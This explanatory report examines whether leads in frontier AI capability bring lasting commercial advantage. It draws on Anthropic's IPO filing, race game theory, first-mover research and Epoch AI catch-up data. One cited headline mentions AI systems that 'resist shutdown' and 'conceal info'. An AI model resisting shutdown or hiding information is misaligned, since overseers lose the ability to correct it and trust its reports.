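# Do Frontier AI Leads Bring Durable Commercial Advantage?

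## Why does it matter whether an AI lead pays?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Businesses pay them to use an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Individuals and offices pay for subscriptions to assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. The companies also sell products built on their models, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Firms such as China's Moonshot are close behind and publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

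The fullest public account of this business is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports from the filing, and total revenue reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. People often quote AI companies' revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. This can be badly misleading in a market growing this fast. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a run rate of about $67 billion, but only $35 billion over the preceding twelve months.

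Some of the people who run these companies also think the technology could end in catastrophe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Amodei was asking developers for restraint, which in this report means delaying, limiting or forgoing training or release for the sake of safety.

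The usual reply is that a developer who holds back alone will lose its customers to those who don't. Anthropic has reasoned similarly. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the company removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors "blazing ahead". In June the company wrote that it would pause only if its rivals at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It also told investors in its IPO prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar ...", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

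Yet Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* highlights that Anthropic also told investors "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI systems. Amodei made a similar argument a year earlier in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), saying that enterprises want models they can control and understand. A customer may like a safe product and still dislike waiting for it, so both things could be true, but the preference for safety lowers the commercial cost of restraint while the dislike of waiting raises it.

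A developer can afford to be quite cautious without waiting for anyone else if a lead brings in little lasting revenue. But if a lead ties up customers for years, caution probably requires an agreement that binds every serious rival. The amount of revenue at stake also matters inside the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

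### The dilemma in four numbers

In the standard game theory model of the fear of losing out, two firms each choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell of the table lists Firm A's payoff first and Firm B's second.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B holds back, Firm A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If Firm B races, Firm A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Firm A therefore does better by racing whatever Firm B does, and Firm B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the four payoffs.

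Both firms get 2 instead of 3 when they race because racing brings hurried work, price cuts, and perhaps a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits, a risk that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models. The 4 and the 1 are claims about markets. The 4 means that a firm racing alone gains enough business to beat the 3 it would get if both held back, and the 1 means that the firm left behind loses so much that it would have done better to race too. If the 4 were 2.5, a firm that trusted its rival to hold back would do best to hold back as well. If the 1 were 2.5, a firm whose rival was racing would no longer have a reason to join in. Short leads would lower the 4 and raise the 1.

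Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, make the same point in words in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five conditions that make cooperation on safety easier. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the cells of the table: high shared gains from cooperating (the 3), high shared losses from mutual defection (the 2), limited gains from exploiting a cautious rival (the 4) and limited losses from being cautious when the rival is not (the 1). They also concede that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist, and that without one companies would be less likely to race to the bottom on safety. They explicitly analyze the more pessimistic case, in which the advantage does exist.

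Formal models of AI races need some rule for who gets the money, and the rules are often very simple. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams divide a market worth a fixed amount per round in proportion to their speed of development. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the two-team version. If the team that skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast as the careful one, it takes *s*/(*s* + 1) of the market. That is 60 percent at one and a half times the speed and 75 percent at three times. The careful team also pays for its precautions, but a careless team earns nothing if its conduct is discovered. Under this formula, speed brings revenue at once, with no allowance for switching costs, loyalty or the time a rival needs to catch up.

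In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a lone unsafe developer gets 2.4 per round and its careful rival gets 0.6. Two unsafe developers get 2.0 each, and two careful ones get 1.0 each. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same four payoffs. Each round taken alone is what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe developers do better than two careful ones. The dilemma appears only because unsafe choices add up to a risk that a company loses everything at the end. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two careful developers do better overall than two unsafe ones.

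The game also has a prize for finishing ahead, and a company that finishes behind gets none of it. The published threshold implies that half of this prize is worth 50 units for every 9 units that each of two careful companies would earn from the rounds, so most of the money comes at the end of the game. It is doubtful that real AI development has such an end. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead.

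### From restraint to lost customers in four links

"Restraint costs market share" sounds like one claim. It is at least four, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Holding back forfeits the capability lead.
2. The capability lead wins customers.
3. Those customers stay once rivals have caught up.
4. Those customers are profitable.

A capability lead is the gap between the best model and a rival's best, measured in test scores or in months until the rival matches it. A developer can hold back and still keep its lead. It may withhold a finished model from the public while its own researchers keep using it, which delays only the release, not the capability. Its lead may also be longer than the delay.

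A lead may also fail to draw customers. If an insurer's model already sorts claims correctly, the insurer gains nothing from a new one that is better at mathematics. Other buyers choose by price, or take whatever their cloud provider offers. But Anthropic itself believes that new models increase use of its services, and revenue with it, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, from the Swedish site Dagens PS.

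When rivals catch up, customers have to decide whether to stay. Their switching cost is what they would lose in money, time or quality by changing supplier. If it is high enough to keep them with a supplier they wouldn't choose afresh, they are in lock-in. Many avoid the choice by multi-homing, which means using several suppliers' models at the same time. Anthropic warns that customers could cut their spending, move to cheaper models or adopt open-source ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), and many of its largest customers have no long contracts. In its prospectus, Anthropic also describes how customers could become harder to dislodge. People who use Claude on their own "become advocates within their organizations", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*,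 and adoption spreads from them to teams and then to the whole organization.

One common measure is net revenue retention, which is what a fixed group of customers spends now as a percentage of what it spent a year earlier. The Tribune puts Anthropic's at about 900 percent, so those customers spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year ago. The measure covers spending with only one supplier, and the same customers may have multiplied their spending with OpenAI too.

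Even loyal customers can be unprofitable. A fast follower lets others go first and matches them soon after, usually at lower cost. It sometimes uses distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. If enough firms do this, rival products become interchangeable and compete mainly on price, which is called commoditization. TechCentral.ie notes that Anthropic acknowledges differentiation among advanced models "may narrow". Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to rented chips and servers, which it owes however the business goes.

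A lead can pay for a while without bringing a durable advantage, meaning extra customers or profit that remain after rivals have matched the model that won them. Suppose a six-month lead brings in an extra $1 billion of profit a month, and then every new customer leaves. The leader has still made an extra $6 billion, which a firm that held back has missed. But holding back loses customers *for good* only if the lead would have brought a durable advantage. Money from investors doesn't remove the need for profit, at least not for long. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, but investors pay for expected profit, which has to come through the same four links.

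### A late start and a slower pace

Some forms of restraint cost an AI company much more than others. Anthropic delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. After a short delay like this, the company can return to its old speed. Lasting restraint means working at a slower pace with no end date, or never building a certain kind of model.

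A single delay affects a firm's position differently from a slower pace of development. If the frontier advances steadily, a firm that stops for one month and then resumes at full speed will still be one month behind two years later. A firm that works at 80 percent of the frontier's pace will be almost five months behind after two years and almost ten after four. This calculation leaves out feedback, which could make a single delay grow. Lost sales might mean less computing power for the next model, or a better model might speed up the research behind its successor. Without some such mechanism, though, we can learn little about a developer that ships a model six weeks late from evidence that slow developers decline.

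Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call to slow down. According to Dagens PS, the company explained that the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones.

A firm's rank also matters less than whether it stays in the leading group. A firm that loses first place can remain in that group, where customers who use several suppliers will keep trying its models. Falling out of the group is worse, because buyers may stop testing its models at all. Anthropic's case for existing seems to require only that it stay in the group. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports Anthropic's position that leading on safety takes advanced models as well as theory and papers. A company in second or third place can build advanced models.

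### Two forecasts from 2023

In the spring of 2023, two documents that were not written for the public came to light less than a month apart. They contained nearly opposite views of how long a lead would last.

One was a slide deck that Anthropic used to seek money from investors. TechCrunch obtained it, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) relays its contents. Anthropic hoped to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend a billion dollars on a model called "Claude-next", ten times as powerful as the AI of the time. In the deck, Anthropic reportedly wrote that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The plural "companies" leaves room for several leaders, so the most natural reading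 is that a small group would stay ahead of everyone else, without any one firm necessarily beating the others in the group. The deck was also written to sell Anthropic to investors, who had good reason to want the forecast to be true.

The other was a memo from inside Google. Fortune (2023) names its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and dates it to early April, although the memo's timeline runs to the 15th. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, introduced it as one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's business. Sernau thought Google had none, and wrote that "we aren't positioned to win this arms race and neither is OpenAI".

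Sernau thought open source would win. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders had adapted it to follow instructions and to run on a laptop. They used LoRA, a technique that stores the changes to a model in a small, separate set of numbers, which cut the price of adapting a model to about $100. In a comparison run by Berkeley researchers, users preferred one such model, Koala, to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau also thought that secrecy would not help Google, because its researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

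That last step makes it awkward to cite the memo in support of restraint. If Sernau was right, a lead is worth little, and so is racing for it. But he also expected people to go elsewhere if a developer limited how they could use its model, and such limits are one form of restraint.

Both forecasts can now be checked, though not equally well. The deck's forecast depends on whether anyone outside the group that trained the best models of 2025/26 has matched a later frontier model, and how soon. The "subsequent cycles" it refers to have barely begun, so any verdict in late 2026 is preliminary. Sernau's prediction that open alternatives would "eventually" eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its stance is hard to refute because it sets no deadline. His claim about what customers will pay for was not qualified in this way, so it can be checked against three and a half years of sales.

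## What does economics say about the advantage of going first?

Anthropic's pitch deck and Sernau's memo took opposite sides in a decades-old debate among economists and marketing researchers. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught that the first firm into a market would win it, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The evidence for this turned out to be quite weak. The theory has held up better, but it implies only that going first can be an advantage under certain market conditions.

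### Three sources of advantage

Most later work starts from *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), which describes three ways a company can benefit from going first. It can profit from technological leadership, because it gains experience before anyone else and can patent what it learns or keep it secret. It can take control of scarce assets, such as good sites, raw materials or skilled staff, before rivals need them. And it can sign up buyers who then face switching costs because they have adapted their own work to its product. For an AI developer, these advantages would be know-how about training, access to chips and researchers, and customers who have written their software around its model.

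Each source of first-mover advantage has a weakness. Followers can often free-ride by copying a technology for less than it cost to develop and selling to buyers who have already learned from the pioneer what the product is for. A firm that buys up assets early has to guess which ones will matter, and pioneers often end up with the wrong ones, as Lieberman and Montgomery noted in a 1998 reassessment, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*. They added that a head start in staff is hard to keep because employees change jobs, and Sernau made the same complaint about Google. Buyers who would not switch for a slightly better product may well switch when a new technology makes the old one obsolete. The 1988 paper also lists inertia, since a firm with an established product is often slow to replace it.

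According to Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, scarce assets seldom bring a large advantage in practice. The entry adds another source of advantage, network effects, which make a product worth more to each buyer as more people use it.

In 1998, Lieberman and Montgomery drew on a decade of new studies to conclude that first-mover advantages fade with time, but are larger if the pioneer has the market to itself for longer. They also concluded that price and advertising affect market share more than the order of entry does. So the length of a lead should matter, and a rival with better pricing can make up for a late start.

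### Pioneers that disappeared

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that earlier researchers had counted the wrong firms. Much of the evidence came from the PIMS database, in which one person at each business said whether it had been "one of the pioneers" of its market. Fifty-two percent of the businesses said they had. Firms that had failed couldn't answer, and after a pioneer fails, a successful rival may come to believe it was first.

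To correct for this, Golder and Tellis traced 50 product categories through 450 articles and 125 books written while each market was young. They counted the first firm to sell a product as the pioneer, whether or not it survived. Sources from the time are less distorted by hindsight. A 1965 article, for example, called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

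The study compared pioneers with early leaders in the 36 categories with full data. Early leaders were the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Market leader at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The average share counts failed pioneers as zero. Surviving pioneers averaged 19 percent, compared with about 30 percent in the earlier studies, so leaving out failed pioneers explains roughly half of the difference between the overall average and the earlier figure. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. The firms that led at the time of the study entered an average of 20 years after the pioneers, or 11 years in the postwar markets.

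People still misidentify market pioneers. Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005) cites Gillette in safety razors and Sony in personal stereos as successful first movers, but Golder and Tellis had reported in 1993 that Star sold safety razors before Gillette and Panasonic sold personal stereos before Sony.

The table leaves out every follower that entered late and failed, because an early leader is by definition a firm that has already succeeded. It therefore doesn't show that following is safer. The result also depends on how each market is defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower because 3M already sold a copier. Lieberman and Montgomery reply that 3M's machine used coated paper, so Xerox could equally count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying.

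Lieberman and Montgomery also discuss a 1997 analysis by VanderWerf and Mahon of 90 tests from 22 studies. It examined the effects of four research practices: measuring success by market share, hand-picking the industries, ignoring differences in firms' abilities and leaving out failed firms. A test that used none of them had an 8 percent chance of finding that pioneers did better. A test that used all four had a 99 percent chance. Leaving out failed firms had no significant effect of its own, while measuring success by market share had a very strong one.

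Market share is a poor guide to how much money a company gives up by holding back, because a pioneer may earn plenty before losing its share, as Golder and Tellis concede. The evidence on profits is thinner, but it doesn't favor pioneers either. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Boulding and Christen found in 2003 that being first lowers long-run profits on average.

### When the technology keeps moving

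Golder and Tellis studied firms that opened new markets. A developer that releases the best AI model is bringing out the next generation of a product that several firms already sell. Research on what happens to leaders when technology changes is therefore more relevant.

Suarez and Lanzolla argue in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (2007) that the advantage depends on how fast the market and the technology change. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of their work, pioneers do best when the market changes slowly and no important technical advance comes along. Fast technical change shortens the useful life of what a pioneer has gained. Its experience is with an old process, its patents cover obsolete methods, and its customers can get something so much better elsewhere that switching is worthwhile.

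European mobile phone operators that pioneered 2G networks had advantages in market share and profit but lost both when 3G arrived, according to a 2016 study described in UCLA Anderson Review.

But the leader can benefit from fast change too. Lieberman and Montgomery review the case of breakfast cereals, where each generation of products differs little from the last and the larger established firms were usually first with the new one. They also review a case where established makers of the equipment that prints circuit patterns on chips struggled to adapt when designs changed radically. If building each frontier model takes much the same skills as building the last, the leading AI developers are more like the cereal companies. Such a developer could lose every lead within months and still be first again with its next model.

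### Low prices first, high prices later

In the late 1980s the economist Paul Klemperer worked out how firms set prices when customers find it costly to leave. In a simplified version of his model, firms A and B sell equally good AI services over two years. Serving a customer costs either firm $100 a year, and a customer who changes supplier spends $30 on testing and rewriting software. Each firm can quote a special price to the other's customers.

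In year 2, B loses money if it offers A's customers a price below $100. Switching costs those customers another $30, so A can charge $130 and keep them. Each customer a firm signs up in year 1 is therefore worth $30 of profit in year 2. Both firms know this in year 1, while customers are still free to choose, so they bid the price down to $70. They lose $30 on each customer that year and earn it back the next.

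Customers pay $200 over the two years, which is exactly what it costs to serve them. So switching costs have changed the timing of payments without creating any profit overall. (In Klemperer's own 1987 model, firms cannot quote special prices to each other's customers. Later prices can then rise as high as if the firms had colluded, because a small price cut attracts nobody.)

Now suppose A has a one-year lead, so B has nothing to sell until year 2, and the service is worth $150 a year to each customer. Short-sighted customers pay $150 in year 1 and $130 in year 2, and A earns $80 from each. Customers who look ahead know that if they wait, the two firms will compete for them in year 2 and charge them only $100. They will therefore pay A at most $120 in year 1, to make up for the extra $30 they would pay in year 2. The table assumes that customers look ahead.

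| Switching cost | Year 1 price if both firms compete | Year 2 price | A's year 1 profit if A is alone | A's year 2 profit, after B arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $70 | $130 | $20 | $30 |
| $1 | $99 | $101 | $49 | $1 |
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $0 |

A's lead is worth $50 per customer in every row. The switching cost determines how much of that money A earns after B has caught up, and those later earnings are what make the advantage durable. When the switching cost is near zero, a company profits from its lead only until a rival catches up.

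The switching cost also determines how much better B has to be to take A's customers. If B's service is worth $20 a year more than A's, A can charge $110, keep its customers and still make $10 on each. If B's is worth $40 more, they leave even if A sells at cost. Customers who use both suppliers have already incurred most of the switching cost, so a much smaller improvement will get them to shift their spending. The actual switching cost for AI customers is an empirical question.

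The model includes no new customers in year 2. In a fast-growing market they may outnumber the old ones, and if A has to charge everyone the same price, it may prefer to keep that price low to compete for them.

### Two firms with the same product

If the switching cost is zero, the year 2 market works as the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described in 1883. Two firms make identical products at the same constant unit cost, either could serve the whole market, and customers buy whichever product is cheaper. If A charges $120, B can take every customer by charging $119. A can then win them back at $118, and the undercutting continues until the price falls to the firms' cost of $100, so competition between just two firms is enough to eliminate the profit.

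In a business like AI, both firms would lose money, because a price of $100 covers only the cost of serving a customer. If each firm has also spent $1 billion training its model, neither recovers any of it. A firm that foresaw this would not train a matching model, and the leader could keep its high price. Bertrand competition therefore occurs only if the leader has a rival that has already paid for training, expects to escape the price war, or doesn't need the profit, such as a company that gives away an open-weight model for other reasons.

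Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapur, computer scientists at Princeton, have applied Bertrand's model to AI developers, but its assumptions are strict, and developers can make a profit when any of them fails. If A can serve customers for $80 while B needs $100, A can charge just under $100 and make almost $20 per customer. If B doesn't have enough computers to serve everyone, A can charge more to the customers B turns away. If A's model is worth $40 a year more than B's, A can charge almost $140 until B matches it. A developer with lower costs can keep making a profit after losing its lead in quality.

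### Learning from users

A lead in users can become a lead in quality if the developer learns from how people use its product. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who have modeled this kind of competition, distinguish learning across users from learning about a single user. When a developer learns across users, one person's corrections improve the product for everybody, which helps attract new customers. When an assistant learns about a single user, such as by remembering their projects, it becomes more useful only to that person. This acts much like a switching cost, since a new assistant would have to learn everything from scratch.

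Whether learning across users protects a leader depends on how soon extra data stops helping. Suppose that after *n* million uses a product reaches *n*/(*n* + 0.1) of its best possible quality. A leader with 10 million uses is at 99 percent and a follower with 1 million is at 91 percent. Once both have ten times as much data, they are at 99.9 and 99 percent. The leader still has ten times the follower's data, but its quality advantage has shrunk from eight percentage points to less than one. If every tenfold increase in data improved the product by the same amount, the quality advantage would not shrink.

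In a 2020 article for Harvard Business Review, Hagiu and Wright add that the data must make a large difference to the product and must not go out of date quickly. Rivals must also be unable to get similar data elsewhere or to copy the improvements. Smart thermostats don't meet these conditions, because a few days of data are enough to learn a household's habits and any competitor can collect that much. In AI, a rival can also copy improvements by distilling the leader's model, which gives it some of what the leader learned from its users without having those users.

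### When a lead should last

A first mover can't keep its advantage unless at least one feature of the market protects it, according to Lieberman's entry. For frontier AI there are five main candidates, and each makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

1. The leader improves its models as fast as rivals catch up. If so, the same developer should have the best model for years at a time, and rivals should need as long to match each new model as they needed for the last. Frequent changes at the top or shrinking delays would count against this.
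2. Switching costs customers more than a better model is worth to them. If so, they should keep spending with their old supplier after a rival releases something clearly better or cheaper. Network effects would produce the same pattern. If spending moves within months, neither protection is strong.
3. User data improve a model in ways that rivals can't reproduce. If so, the products with the most users should pull further ahead in quality. A developer with few users that matches them would be strong evidence against this.
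4. The leader controls something that followers can't buy. If so, well-funded newcomers should fail to reach the frontier for lack of chips, staff or access to customers. A newcomer that gets there within a year or two would refute this.
5. The leader can serve customers more cheaply than its rivals can. If so, it should still make money on each customer after rivals have matched its model and prices have fallen. If its margins collapse along with prices, it has no such advantage.

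If all five fail, a lead should earn money until a rival matches it and almost nothing afterwards.

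## How quickly do rivals match a frontier model, and how do they do it?

Two of the five predictions in the last section concern how fast rivals catch up. One is that a single developer should stay in front for years, and the other is that well-funded newcomers should fail to reach the frontier. Checking either prediction requires judging which of two models is better, which is surprisingly hard.

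### One scale for many tests

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Most benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Once all serious models get nearly every task right, their scores are too similar to distinguish them, and a test hard enough for new models is far too hard for old ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining results from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

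The institute explains its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a single capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, a model at 160 should score 88 percent, and a model at 170 should score 98 percent. The first ten points of capability add 38 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 10, because the score is nearing its maximum of 100 percent. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores at once. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

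Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

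The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it is built from. Developers can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and a specialized model may score badly even though it is excellent at its own job. Old scores also shift a little whenever new results are added.

### Who has been in front

GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead of the 17, at 98 days.

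But seven weeks understates how far ahead the leaders were, because developers often replace their own best model. A better measure of a capability lead is the time until another developer's model scores higher. In the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, rivals had passed 16 of the leaders that came after GPT-4, taking a median of 90 days. The table gives some examples.

| Leading model | First model from another developer to score higher | Days |
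|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI, September 2024) | R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
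| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

The waits have not become shorter since GPT-4. The median wait was 78 days for the six leaders released in 2024 and about 100 days for the ten that followed.

OpenAI made 12 of the 17 models that took first place after GPT-4 in the September scores, Anthropic made three and Google made two. OpenAI held first place for about four-fifths of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three spells of roughly six or seven months. So a customer who always bought from OpenAI would usually have had the top-scoring model, even though newer models, often OpenAI's own, quickly overtook each leader.

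The day counts make these rankings look more certain than they are. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score is 121 to 130. The 216 days also overstate o3's lead, since Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, came within 0.2 points after 84 days. Some changes at the top appear only in certain editions of the index. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.7 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, but by September it was 1.6 points behind.

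The evidence for the first prediction is therefore mixed. One developer has been ahead most of the time, but a rival has usually caught up within a few months. A developer that paused for three months would often have lost first place but would still have been close to the leaders.

### The distance to open-weight models

Open-weight models affect prices more than closed rivals do, because any company with enough computers can sell access to them. To measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier, Epoch AI took the best one on each day from January to late May 2026 and looked for the last date on which it would have matched the frontier. On average, that date was four months earlier. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

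The four-month average lag uses a lenient definition of "level", which counts an open-weight model as level unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average lag becomes six months. The average gap was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. Six or seven months is probably a fairer estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to become as good as a closed one.

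In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

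Other measurements fall in a similar range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rated its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, one for cyber skills and one for visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

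| Measure | Source | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, statistical ties count as level | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| ECI, open-weight model must score higher | Epoch AI | 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
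| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 months |

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing, because AISI found a shrinking lag while Epoch found a slightly growing one. AISI warns that its result is not evidence about other skills. AISI also doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skills that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In a joint British and American test, a newer open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far worse than the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

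Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within about a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that it would be hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, and that companies have to keep improving their models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

### Differences that a test can miss

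These lags may understate how far behind a rival is on the work a buyer needs done. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. CAISI also built a private test, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a whole command-line program in another programming language. Hidden tests check whether the new version works. GLM-5.2 scored 42 on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

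One explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. AISI also thinks its own setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the PortBench result is hard to dismiss, although it is only one test.

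Long jobs also magnify small differences. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such jobs, and a model at 99.5 percent finishes 61 percent. The two would score almost the same on a benchmark of short questions, but a company that uses AI to write software would notice the difference within a day. By the rough conversion from index points to METR's time horizon, an eight-point gap means the closed model can handle tasks about three times as long.

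SemiAnalysis, the consulting firm that published Sernau's memo, sees a big difference in usefulness between DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, and the open-weight models of summer 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work," which is surely an exaggeration. They add that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. If they're right, the gap that matters to buyers may have narrowed in 2026 even though the gap in test scores stayed the same.

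### Is capital the only barrier?

In May 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans told a Fortune conference that access to capital was the only thing protecting leading AI developers from competitors (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*). He saw no network effects or other barriers to entry, and took DeepSeek, which he said had cost around $1.6 billion, as proof that anyone with enough money could build a model to rival the best.

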